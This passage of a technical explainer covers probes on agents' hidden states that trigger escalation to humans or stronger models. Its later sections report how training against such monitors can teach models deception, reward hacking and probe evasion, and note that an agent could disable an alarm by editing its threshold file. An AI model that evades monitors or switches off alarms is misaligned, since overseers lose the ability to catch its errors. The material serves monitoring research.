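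A correct alarm also has to lead to a useful action. After the system blocked a purchase in WebShop, the agent often wandered through the site instead of selecting the missing option. The agent made 46 purchases with the probe, compared with 78 without it.

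## How does a probe's score become a decision to escalate?

A probe's score estimates risk, and the system needs a rule to turn that estimate into a decision. The simplest rule is to escalate when the expected harm from an error outweighs the burden of a review.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's answer or action is wrong, L the cost of an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of a review. If the agent proceeds, the expected cost is p × L. If the system escalates and the reviewer always fixes the error, the cost is c. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

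p × L > c, or p > c / L

When an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the system should escalate every case with an error probability above 5%. The reviewer will find nothing wrong with most cases near that threshold, but checking 20 of them costs about as much as the one error they contain.

Suppose that an agent completes 1,000 tasks and makes 100 errors, and that an error costs 20 and a review costs 1.

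| Policy | Missed errors | Cost of missed errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Probe with 70% recall, 10% false alarms | 30 | 600 | 160 | 760 |
| Probe with 30% recall, 10% false alarms | 70 | 1,400 | 120 | 1,520 |
| Probe with 95% recall, 50% false alarms | 5 | 100 | 545 | 645 |

At a false alarm rate of 10%, the probe needs a recall of about 57% to beat reviewing everything. The last row shows what might happen if the developer lowered the threshold of the probe with 70% recall. The 385 extra reviews catch only 25 more errors, but missing those errors would have cost 500. When reviews are cheap, a high false alarm rate can be the better choice.

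A fall in recall is easy to miss because reviewers see only the flagged cases. If recall drops from 70% to 30% when the agent's tasks change, the number of reviews falls from 160 to 120, which may look like an improvement. To notice the problem, the developer also has to review a random sample of the cases the probe did not flag.

The savings are smaller if the agent reports some of the same errors itself, since those cases would reach a reviewer anyway.

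### Probabilities, thresholds and quotas

To apply the rule directly, the system needs calibrated scores. If a probe halves every probability, its AUROC stays the same, but a case with an 8% chance of error gets a score of 4% and skips review, even though its expected cost without review is 1.6 and a review costs 1. The scores also have to distinguish riskier cases from safer ones. If a probe gave all 1,000 tasks a 10% chance of error, the rule would send every one of them to review.

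A developer can also choose a threshold without probabilities, by trying every threshold on a log of labelled cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. If reviewers can handle only 100 cases a day, the system can send them the 100 with the highest scores. Both methods need only a good ranking, but the best threshold may change if the costs or the tasks do.

Probabilities are most useful when the stakes differ between cases. If a review costs $1 and a mistake in a draft email costs $2, the email is worth reviewing when the chance of a mistake is above 50%. For a database deletion that could cost $1,000, the threshold is 0.1%. A ranking alone can't set these separate thresholds. Checking whether a probe is accurate near 0.1% would take thousands of labelled cases, so the developer might do better to review every deletion.

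Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a limit on what inaccurate probabilities can cost. If the system escalates at the point where both options cost the same, the average excess cost per decision is at most

L × average |p̂ − p|

where p̂ is the estimated probability of error and p is the best estimate that anyone could make from the same signals. With L = 20 and an average gap of three percentage points, the limit is 0.6 per task, or 600 for the 1,000 tasks. That is more than the 240 that the probe with 70% recall saves over reviewing everything. The actual loss would usually be lower, since a wrong estimate does no harm unless it moves a case across the threshold. Expected calibration error can miss part of the gap, so Shaikh recommends the Brier score.

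### When the stronger model can also be wrong

The cost rule assumes that escalation always fixes the error. Shaikh drops this assumption for a small model that can hand its work to a larger one while it is still writing. The system should escalate when

b < q − c/L + mκ/L

where b is the small model's chance of success, q is the larger model's, m is the number of tokens the small model still has to write, and κ is the cost of each. Ignoring the last term, an error cost of 20 and an escalation cost of 1 give a threshold of q − 0.05. If the larger model is always right, the system escalates when the chance of error is above 5%, as before. If it is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 15%.

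This version can escalate too early because it leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, it escalated 62% of questions at the first token. A version that included this value escalated 40% of questions in total and was more accurate (96.0% compared with 93.4%).

Shaikh also tested a simpler policy, with one fixed threshold, on 257 Python tasks. The small model was Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, and the larger one was the 7B version. The signal came from token probabilities, not hidden states, and predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758 by the end of the answer. With a threshold of 50%, the system escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Accuracy rose from 62.3% for the small model alone to 74.7%. Escalating the same share at random would have given about 69%. The two models together generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone,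 because the system abandoned many answers early, but each token from the larger model takes more compute.

The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed. Its overall score of 80.9% implies that it also failed six of the 160 that the small one solved. The cost rule can include both effects. Let r be the share of wrong answers that escalation corrects and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Escalation then pays when

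p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × d × L

which gives a threshold of

p > (c/L + d) / (r + d)

This reduces to the original rule when r = 1 and d = 0, and to Shaikh's rule without the last term when r = q and d = 1 − q. Shaikh's results give r = 56% and d = 4%, so the threshold is about 15% with the costs used above.

With these rates, the probe with 70% recall in the 1,000-task example now has a total cost of about 1,450, compared with 2,000 for no review. Escalating everything would cost about 2,560 and become the worst policy, because the larger model would leave 44 errors uncorrected and add about 34 new ones.

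### LEASH

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh et al., 2026) uses a weak agent's hidden states to decide when a stronger agent should take over. The agents operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The paper tests four open models as the weak agent. The strong agent is Claude Opus 5, which also breaks each task into subgoals and checks whether the weak agent has reached them.

To build the probe, they ran the weak agent on 99 reference tasks and saved hidden states from its last layer, at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of each action. They labelled the prompt states by whether the task succeeded, and the action states mostly by whether Opus 5 judged the current subgoal complete. The alarm score for a new hidden state h is

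u(h) = d²(h, successes) − d²(h, failures)

where d is the distance from h to the average of each group. It is a Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which the hidden states vary a lot anyway. When the two squares are written out, the terms with h squared cancel, so the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant. It is therefore a linear probe. Wang and colleagues call the method training-free because it needs no gradient descent, but it does need labelled runs.

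The thresholds follow a quota rather than a cost rule. A check before the first action escalates the 25% of reference tasks with the highest scores. A check on every later action escalates a third of the remainder, for a total of

0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.50

The researchers set the later threshold from the highest score in each run, because a single step above it triggers escalation. On 262 new tasks from OSWorld, the same benchmark of desktop work used to set the threshold, the system escalated between 43% and 64% of tasks rather than the intended 50%.

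The next table compares LEASH with random escalation at almost the same rate. Opus 5 working alone solved 72.9% of the tasks at $0.51 each.

| Weak agent | Escalated | Success alone | Random escalation | LEASH | LEASH, cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 45% | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64% | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% | $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 | 43% | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% | $0.35 |
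| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% | $0.36 |

With Qwen3.5, LEASH solved two more tasks than Opus 5 alone and cost 19% less. With the other three agents, it cost about 30% less but solved fewer tasks than Opus 5.

These gains came from a weak signal. During a run, the probe's AUROC was 0.609 for Nemotron-3 and 0.575 for Qwen3.8-27B. Before the first action, it was 0.749 for Nemotron-3 and 0.600 for Qwen3.8-27B, though token probabilities did better for Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.671. A weak signal can still be useful here because Opus 5 is much better than the agents it replaces and an unnecessary handoff mostly costs money. Even random escalation added 10 to 24 percentage points.

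Wang and colleagues also report that the AUROC rose to 0.997 when they split the steps into training and test data without keeping each task's steps together. Such a score can easily mislead, because steps from the same run share most of their context and often their label, so the probe could score well by identifying the run instead of the problem.

### Checks on the stronger agent

After the handoff, LEASH uses the weak model as an observer, because nobody outside Anthropic can read the hidden states of Opus 5. At every third step, the weak model receives the strong agent's actions so far and the current screen, and proposes an action. LEASH never carries out this action, but it scores the hidden state that produced it. If the score is in the top 10% of the reference scores, LEASH discards the strong agent's next action and asks the agent to reconsider with more reasoning.

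With Qwen3.5 as the observer, the success rate was 73.7% with these checks and 67.9% without them, a difference of 15 tasks. The checks probably account for only part of this. They interrupted the strong agent on 31 tasks, and the system solved 20 of those with the checks and 15 without them. On 137 escalated tasks where no check interrupted the agent, the system solved 102 in the run with checks and 95 in the run without. Something other than the interruptions, such as chance variation between runs, must explain that seven-task difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the effect of the interruptions.

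### Predicting a closed model's success with an open one

Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, used an open model's hidden states to choose which of several models should answer a question. The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, call the open model the encoder. It reads the question but doesn't answer it. A small neural network then uses its hidden states to estimate each candidate's chance of success. The question goes to the candidate with the highest value of

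λ × estimated chance of success − (1 − λ) × estimated cost

where the cost is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Lugoloobi and colleagues used a similar score, but trained each probe on the hidden states of the model whose success it predicted. Here the candidates can be closed models, because the developer needs only a record of which questions each one answered correctly.

The largest gains came from a group of 11 large models that included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Qwen3.5-122B as the encoder, simple probes predicted each model's success with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.91. The next table shows the gains over the best single model, in percentage points, for the full router and for the best router that used only the question's text.

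| Candidates | Best single model | Perfect choice | Gain, hidden states | Gain, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 large models | 65.4% | 89.3% | 10.9 | 8.3 |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | 92.0% | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | 89.4% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Most of the benefit was available without hidden states. The router for the large models cut costs by 74% compared with sending every question to the most expensive model, but the text-only router cut them by 70%. The router had little to gain in the mixed group, where all nine models answered more than half of the questions correctly.

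The hidden states were more useful on unfamiliar questions. Varshney and colleagues left Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, out of the training data for the mixed group and then tested the router on it. The router's average AUROC was 0.637, compared with at most 0.554 for the text-only routers. But its accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when the training data included such questions. A milder change, from science questions to humanities, lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. An open model's hidden states can therefore help on new topics, but the developer still needs labelled examples from the hardest ones.

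### Accurate warnings, worse results

In LEASH and the router, a stronger or better-suited model takes on the task. A system can also use an alarm to interrupt an agent and then let it continue. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Intervention Paradox* that this can do more harm than good even when the alarm seems accurate. Their alarm was a critic, a separate 0.6-billion-parameter language model trained to predict from the text of a run whether it would fail. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on 21 held-out tasks.

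When the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its context. The researchers tried both responses with calibrated and uncalibrated scores, which gave four variants. The table shows success rates on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The last two columns show simulated upper limits, one from interrupting only the runs that would have failed and the other from always picking the better of two finished runs.

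| Agent | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant | Perfect prediction | Better of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

No variant helped any of the three agents, and every variant badly hurt MiniMax-M2.1's performance. Almost all the harm came from interruptions at the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. After an interruption, the agent often abandoned that answer, started an unnecessary search and set off further alarms.

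The critic may also have been less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In a test with Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 51% with the critic's interruptions and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate. But a better critic would have helped only a little, since even perfect prediction added 4 to 8 percentage points. Picking the better of two finished runs has more potential, though a probe would need a high within-task AUROC to do it.

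Vasudev and colleagues give a condition for switching such a system on. If p is the share of runs that fail without it, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils, the success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive when p > d / (r + d). This is the earlier threshold with no review cost, but here it applies to the system as a whole. The rates r and d include how often the critic intervenes, so they change with its threshold.

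The researchers suggest estimating the three numbers by running about 50 tasks with and without the system. They did this for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld's household tasks, where the agent failed 89% of the time. The system rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes, which gives a threshold failure rate of 82%. The agent's failure rate was above this threshold, so they predicted a benefit, and on the full set of 202 tasks the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. A 50-task pilot gives only a rough estimate of d, the share of successes spoiled, because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time completes only five or six of the tasks.

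### Where an intervention helps

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the effect of intervening at every step of a run except the last. They recorded 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They then returned to each of these steps, made one of four interventions, and let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. The interventions were a prompt to reflect, feedback from a critic, advice based on past failures, and a next action written by a stronger model.

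Their 14 alarm signals came from token probabilities, not from hidden states, and included the P(True) self-judgement that Kadavath and colleagues introduced. On AppWorld, a classifier that combined all 14 recognised failed runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the signals that best recognised failed runs were not the best at finding the step where an intervention would help. Across the signals, the rank correlation between performance on the two tasks was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. P(True) was one of the weakest failure detectors for Gemma and worse than guessing for Qwen, yet it was the most consistent guide to where to intervene. It was still a poor guide, as its scores had a typical rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of intervening at each step.

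A step can be wrong without being a good place to intervene. In runs that an intervention could rescue, the first step judged wrong in hindsight usually came in the last third of the run, while the most helpful interventions came in the middle. By the middle, the agent may already have taken an approach that can't succeed, even though no single step looks wrong yet.

On AppWorld, intervening at a random step also lowered the scores of successful runs, by an average of up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the drop may be chance, because a second attempt at a successful run can only do as well or worse.

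Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured change in score instead of on whether the run failed. The monitor intervenes at the step with the highest predicted benefit, if that benefit exceeds a threshold. They chose the threshold to keep the share of successful runs that the monitor interrupts under a limit, usually called a harm budget, of between 5% and 30%. This limit is only a target, whereas Ruan and colleagues' method requires tests on new runs for a guarantee.

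The monitor raised the average score in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent, and intervention timing (during or after the run), with a mean gain of 7.8 points. On AppWorld, intervening in every run would have lowered Qwen's success rate by 9.9 points. The choice of training label mattered most when the monitor could inspect the finished run and go back to an earlier step. In that setting, Gemma's success rate on AppWorld was 69.0% without a monitor, 69.3% with one trained on failure labels, and 73.4% with one trained on measured benefit. When the monitor had to act during the run, the two labels gave much closer results, 72.5% and 73.6%.

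A correctness probe is trained on failure labels, so it has the same limitation when the agent continues after an alarm. A developer could instead train a probe to predict the benefit of escalation, but would have to rerun the agent from many steps to get the labels. Li and colleagues did not test hidden states as an input. Their results also apply less directly to a full handoff, where the weaker agent doesn't have to recover from an interruption. In that case, the developer needs to know how often the human or stronger model turns a wrong result into a right one, and how often it does the reverse.

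### Access to the hidden states

A company can run a probe on a closed model it trained, and anyone can run one on an open model they host themselves. A customer who uses a closed model through an online service usually receives only its text. Shaikh notes that many services provide token probabilities only after the answer is complete, or not at all. The model's stated confidence can be a poor substitute. When Li and colleagues asked Gemma for its confidence, it gave the maximum at 86% of steps.

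Such a customer can run an open model on the same text, as the NVIDIA router does before an answer and LEASH does during a run. This takes little extra computing when the open model only has to read the question. For the group of 11 large models, this step added 0.8% to both the cost and the response time of Varshney and colleagues' router. Observing a run takes more computing because the open model has to process each new screen and propose an action.

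Alternatively, the provider could run the probe and send the customer its score. The provider has the hidden states, but the customer knows how much harm an error would do, so a calibrated probability would be much more useful than an alarm. The customer would also need to check the calibration on their own tasks, because the provider's training data may be quite different from those tasks.

### Can the agent see or override the trigger?

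In LEASH, a program outside the model computes the score, compares it with the threshold and gives control to Opus 5. The weak agent plays no part in the decision, and the score doesn't appear in its context. Shaikh uses the term "self-escalation", but in that method too an outside program compares the estimate with the threshold, and the small model doesn't choose to ask for help.

When a later check interrupts the strong agent in LEASH, the agent receives a prompt to consider whether its approach can still complete the task, but it may continue as before. The prompt doesn't include the weak model's proposed action, so the weak model can't steer the agent towards a particular one. In Vasudev and colleagues' system, the agent can ignore a warning and can retry an action that the system has undone.

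An agent that can override the trigger can dismiss false alarms, but it may also dismiss alarms about errors it would defend. If the purpose is to catch those errors, the alarm should go directly to a human or another model. The program that runs the probe also needs protection from the agent. If an agent with a command line can edit the file that contains the threshold, it can switch off the alarm without changing its hidden states.

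## What happens to a probe when the model is trained further?

Developers often keep training a model after fitting a correctness probe to it. If the probe then raises fewer alarms, the number of alarms alone doesn't show whether the model is making fewer errors or the probe is missing more of them.

Further training can accidentally disrupt a probe by changing the hidden states for unrelated reasons. A different risk arises when a developer uses the probe's score to choose between outputs or to reward the model. Both uses create optimisation pressure, meaning training or selection that favours lower alarm scores, whether or not anyone intended it.

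### Ordinary training

When training changes a model's weights, the same text produces different hidden states, but the probe keeps its old weights and threshold. As with questions on a new topic, if the probe's scores all shift by the same amount, their ranking stays the same but the threshold is in the wrong place, so the system may escalate too few or too many cases.

Further training can also spoil a probe's ranking of answers. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the probe uses the first as its alarm score. An error at (2, 1) scores 2, and a correct answer at (0, −1) scores 0. If training rotates all the hidden states 90 degrees counterclockwise, the error moves to (−1, 2) and the correct answer to (1, 0). The correct answer now has the higher alarm score. The hidden states still contain the information needed to tell the two apart, because a new probe that used the second number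 would again give scores of 2 and 0.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that hidden states drift in continued training and describes a repair that needs no labels. The researchers run the old and new versions of the model on the same texts and fit a matrix A and a vector b so that

A·h<sub>new</sub> + b ≈ h<sub>old</sub>

Converting the hidden state before the old probe reads it restored the probe's performance in all nine cases. Undoing a rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift. In other experiments, new probes trained on the changed model were also less accurate, which means the information itself was gone and no conversion could restore it.

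A correctness probe may need new labels even if the conversion works. Suppose further training teaches the model to answer questions it used to get wrong. A P(IK) probe that reads converted hidden states would tend to estimate the old model's chance of success, so the system would escalate questions the new model can answer.

Some probes keep working without adjustment after the model is trained further. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests still worked on a distilled successor, a model trained on another model's outputs. It also cites earlier work in which probes often transferred to versions of a model trained to follow instructions.

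A probe can also fail when the model's weights stay the same. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) studied methods that instead train extra vectors to steer the model like a prompt. The old probe's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.77–0.83 to 0.16–0.73. Retraining the probe brought the score back to 0.74–0.80. But padding of the same length caused a similar drop, so much of the loss may have come from the longer input rather than from what the vectors had learned. A developer who rewrites an agent's instructions should therefore test the probe again, even if the model has not been trained further.

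### Choosing outputs by the probe's score

Suppose a system makes an agent try again until the probe doesn't flag its answer. The probe flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and on one hard question only 5% of attempts are right. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 are right and 45 of those pass the probe. The other 950 are wrong, and 285 of them pass. So 86% of the answers that pass are wrong.

Selection has raised accuracy from 5% to 14%, but it has also removed every alarm, and the probe misses all the remaining errors. If the probe detects only whether a question is hard and doesn't distinguish between attempts, retrying would remove the alarm without raising accuracy.

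The system can keep the alarm by counting rejected attempts. The probe flags 67% of attempts on this question, but it would flag 16% on a question that the agent gets right 90% of the time.

Using probes to select outputs can still produce real improvements. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had Gemma 3 12B write up to 256 corrections for each doubtful claim and used probes to choose one. The share of false claims that the chosen text corrected or properly withdrew rose with the number of samples. At 256 samples, it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma graded its own corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate model with access to web search, judged the results, so the gain was more than a better probe score.

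### Reading a frozen copy

In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs receives a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more likely. If the reward comes from a probe, it can rise because the model makes fewer errors, because the hidden states change while the text stays the same, or because the model produces more text that the probe wrongly rates as good.

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, prevented changes in the hidden states from raising the reward. They trained one model to write practice tasks that another model, the solver, would get right in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver on every new task would have taken a lot of compute, so they used a probe to predict whether a task fell in that range. The probe is similar to a P(IK) probe, but it uses one model's hidden states to predict another model's success.

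The probe didn't read the hidden states of the model in training. Wolf and colleagues passed each new task through a frozen copy, which is the original model with its weights held fixed, and gave the probe that copy's hidden states:

reward(x) = probe(h<sub>frozen</sub>(x))

where x is the text of a valid task. Neither the probe nor the copy changes, so a text that scores 0.3 at the start of training still scores 0.3 at the end. The model in training can raise its reward only by writing different text.

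That text can still exploit the probe's mistakes. The table shows the results of Wolf and colleagues' training of the task writer on programming puzzles for solvers with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They measured the share of useful tasks by running the solver, not the probe.

| Task writer | Useful, 3B solver | Commonest topic, 3B | Useful, 7B solver | Commonest topic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.1% | 32% | 5.3% | 29% |
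| Trained on one probe | 20.0% | 74% | 12.6% | 67% |
| Trained on the lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 69% | 9.8% | 54% |

The share of useful tasks roughly doubled, but for the 3B solver nearly three quarters of all tasks were now about sorting. The probe didn't measure variety, so this concentration isn't in itself an error. In a small follow-up, Wolf and colleagues trained a second probe on tasks that the first had wrongly rated as useful. With both probes in the reward, the task writer kept most of the gain without concentrating on sorting, which suggests that the first probe's mistakes had contributed to the concentration.

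### Hallucination probes as a reward

Prasad and colleagues applied the same idea to false claims. Gemma answered the prompts for long factual answers that Obeso and colleagues had collected, and Gemini labelled about five million claims in Gemma's answers. One probe locates each claim in the text, and another estimates whether the claim is false. If the estimate is at least 0.7, Gemma receives a separate prompt asking it to keep, correct or retract the claim.

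The reward comes from two further probes, one estimating whether a correction succeeded and the other whether a retraction did. Both read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which also checks that the response is readable and specific. A good correction gets a higher reward than a good retraction, and keeping the claim gets none. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini judge every response.

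After 360 training steps, false claims fell by 58% when the system used all the probes and chose each correction from 32 samples. This figure doesn't count false claims that the model later corrected or retracted. The trained model made 10% fewer false claims before any correction. Inserting corrections as the model wrote reduced false claims in the rest of the answer, which accounted for another 35 percentage points. The corrections and retractions themselves accounted for the remaining 13 points. Much of the improvement didn't need training, since the original Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same detection probes and inserted corrections.

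The probes that detect false claims were not used to compute the reward, but they determined which claims the model practised on. In the final tests they ran on the trained model's own hidden states, so a large shift in those states could have made them inaccurate. The next table uses Prasad and colleagues' counts, averaged over three runs. In the last two rows, the system sampled one correction per flagged claim.

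| Model and use of corrections | False claims per answer | Missed by the probes | Recall | False alarms per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, not inserted | 17.5 | 6.6 | 62% | 1.2 |
| Trained, not inserted | 15.8 | 6.2 | 61% | 1.3 |
| Original, inserted | 13.0 | 5.0 | 62% | 1.2 |
| Trained, inserted | 9.7 | 4.3 | 56% | 1.0 |

Recall hardly changed when the system kept corrections out of the answer. When the system inserted them, recall fell by six points, but the number of missed errors also fell. The drop in alarms in this experiment therefore reflected a drop in errors.

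The reward probes also kept working after further training. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose between corrections, the success rate was almost the same whether the probes used hidden states from the trained model or the frozen copy.

Training made Gemma much less likely to stand by a correct claim that the probe had flagged. It did so in a little over a third of these cases before training and almost never afterwards, probably because keeping a claim earned no reward. This matters for escalation because an agent trained this way would be no help in recognising false alarms.

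The evidence has two main weaknesses. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the model may have learned to match Gemini's judgements even where they are wrong, though the researchers also checked cases by hand. The training also lasted only 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues say that with more training, evading the probe might become easier for the model than learning the intended behaviour.

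### Training with lie detectors and monitors

Models trained against a detector can learn to evade it. Two studies measured which conditions made better outcomes more likely. Their probes mostly target deception or reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task), so applying their results to correctness probes is an extrapolation.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of simulated people who preferred a deceptive response to a truthful one unless a linear probe had flagged the deception. A truthful response was worth 1, an undetected deceptive one 2, and a detected one −1.

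With a recall of c, a deceptive response is worth

2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c

on average. This is less than 1 whenever recall is above one third, so a modest detector might seem good enough. It wasn't, because the calculation assumes that recall stays the same on the responses that training produces. When the detector had a recall of 57%, 93% of the trained model's responses were deceptive. With a recall of 95%, 8% were.

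These two results come from a method that samples new responses from the model during training. A method that learned only from existing pairs of responses kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of recall. A stronger penalty for departing from the starting model's behaviour also helped, especially when recall was only about 70%. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a recall above 90%, training on existing responses, a strong penalty, and a separate monitor not used in training. They started from a model that was already fairly honest, and they doubt that developers of the largest models would accept such a strong penalty.

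In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on coding, medical advice and short biographies. Each task's reward had a flaw the model could exploit. The researchers tried two kinds of monitor, probes and separate language models acting as judges, and repeated each experiment ten times.

A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it worked during training. The researchers simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. On the coding task, these did as well as or better than real monitors with the same or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn. Wolf and colleagues likewise found that an accurate, calibrated probe did not necessarily provide a useful reward, because it may give nearly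 the same score to everything the model currently writes.

The biography task is the closest to correctness. The model was rewarded for the number of facts as well as their truth, and it learned to add facts at the expense of accuracy. The probe's recall was 68% on its own training data but about 30% on the false claims that emerged as the model was trained. Penalising flagged biographies didn't reduce the problem. A redesign with a lower threshold, easier tasks and a different way of using the flags reduced it by 9 percentage points. A stronger language model used as a judge, with a similar redesign, reduced it by 86 points. Probes did better on medical advice, where the redesign brought the rate of misleading agreement with patients down to that of a model trained without the flawed reward.

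Reward hacking was also less common on easier coding problems. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easy problems ended in reward hacking, compared with all runs on the hard ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that a model that often solves the problem can earn its reward without hacking. If the same holds for correctness probes, training pressure to lower the probe's alarm would do the most harm on tasks that the agent can't do. Although a model can usually choose to be honest rather than deceptive, it can't make itself know an answer, so it may be able to lower the alarm only in ways that leave the error uncorrected. Prasad and colleagues' model always had an honest alternative, because it earned some reward for retracting a claim.

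### When escalation costs the agent its reward

Training might teach a model to avoid triggering a probe even if the probe's score isn't part of the reward. Suppose a company trains an agent on records of its own work. A completed task gets a reward of 1, and a task that the probe sends to a human gets 0 because the agent didn't finish it. If two runs are equally wrong but the probe flags only one, the other gets the higher reward unless someone notices the error. Training would therefore favour whatever kept the probe's score low.

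This argument is an inference that none of the studies described here tested with escalation. Cundy and Gleave make the related point that if people who label training data see a probe's alarm and choose differently because of it, the probe already influences training.

The strength of the pressure depends on what happens to errors that the probe misses. Let q be the share that someone later discovers, P the penalty for a discovered error, and e the reward for an escalated task. A missed error earns more than an escalated one when

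(1 − q) − qP > e

If the company discovers 10% of missed errors and applies no penalty, a missed error earns the agent 0.9 on average and an escalated one earns nothing. A penalty of 9 for each discovered error would remove the advantage. If the company discovers half of them, a penalty of 1 is enough. The company could also reward the agent for escalated tasks, but if the reward is too large, the agent gains by triggering the alarm on work it could have done.

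The argument fails if the developer adds the probe only after training, or if a reliable check, such as a complete set of tests, decides the reward for every task. But a company can select against a probe without training anything. If a manager compares two versions of an agent and keeps the one with fewer escalations, they could be choosing the version whose errors the probe misses.

### Keeping the alarm reliable

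The simplest safeguard is to keep the escalation probe out of the reward. Prasad and colleagues never used their detection probes as a reward, and those probes kept nearly all their recall on unaltered answers. They did not train a second model with those probes in the reward, so we can't tell how much keeping them out helped.

Escalation can affect the reward indirectly, so a developer may also have to decide what to do with escalated runs. Wong and colleagues compared penalising flagged outputs with dropping them from the training data. They measured drift by scoring the same text with the trained model's hidden states and with the original model's. Dropping the outputs stopped the drift, but the model still learned to exploit the flawed reward. Removing escalated runs from the training data might therefore protect the probe's reading of the hidden states, but errors the probe misses would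 still earn a reward.

Having the probe read a frozen copy of the model gives similar protection, but it requires running a second model, and the probe can't use anything the trained model learned after the copy was made. That loss may be small for finished answers, since Obeso and colleagues found that probes worked almost as well on text written by other models.

Developers can also refit the probe as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared a fixed probe with one updated after every training step. Both probes read the model in training, not a frozen copy, and their scores were the only signal for better behaviour. With the fixed probe, the training loss fell to zero, but the model kept complying with harmful requests. With the updated probe, harmful compliance fell substantially. In a separate experiment on honesty, training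 with updated probes raised Qwen3-14B's score on a test of lying under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75.

The researchers then trained new linear probes on the finished models. These reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training. The main test used existing examples rather than the trained model's own remaining failures, so it shows that the information was still in the hidden states but doesn't measure the recall an alarm would have in use. The updated probes also had side effects, such as many garbled responses from the trained models in the harmfulness experiments.

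Refitting a correctness probe requires fresh labels on the new model's own outputs. Wong and colleagues trained one probe on outputs from three earlier training runs. When they repeated those runs with this probe, it prevented reward hacking and the hidden states did not drift. In new runs with the data in a different order, the probe still reduced hacking, but the hidden states drifted about as much as with an ordinary probe. Refitting once on a sample from an earlier run may therefore not be enough.

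The developer still has to review a large enough random sample of unflagged tasks, because neither keeping the probe out of the reward nor refitting it shows whether the probe still works. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with 100 errors, a probe with a recall of 70% leaves 840 tasks unflagged, and 30 of them contain errors. With a recall of 30%, it leaves 880 unflagged, and 70 contain errors. A random sample of 50 unflagged tasks would contain about two errors in the first case and four in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of 200 would contain about 7 and 16, and that difference is usually large enough to notice.

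No study described here tested such audits as a safeguard for escalation, but they should reveal changes like the fall in recall from 68% to about 30% on biographies. A second monitor is a weaker substitute. After Wong and colleagues trained models against one language-model judge, the accuracy of three judges not used in training also fell, by 30 to 34 percentage points.
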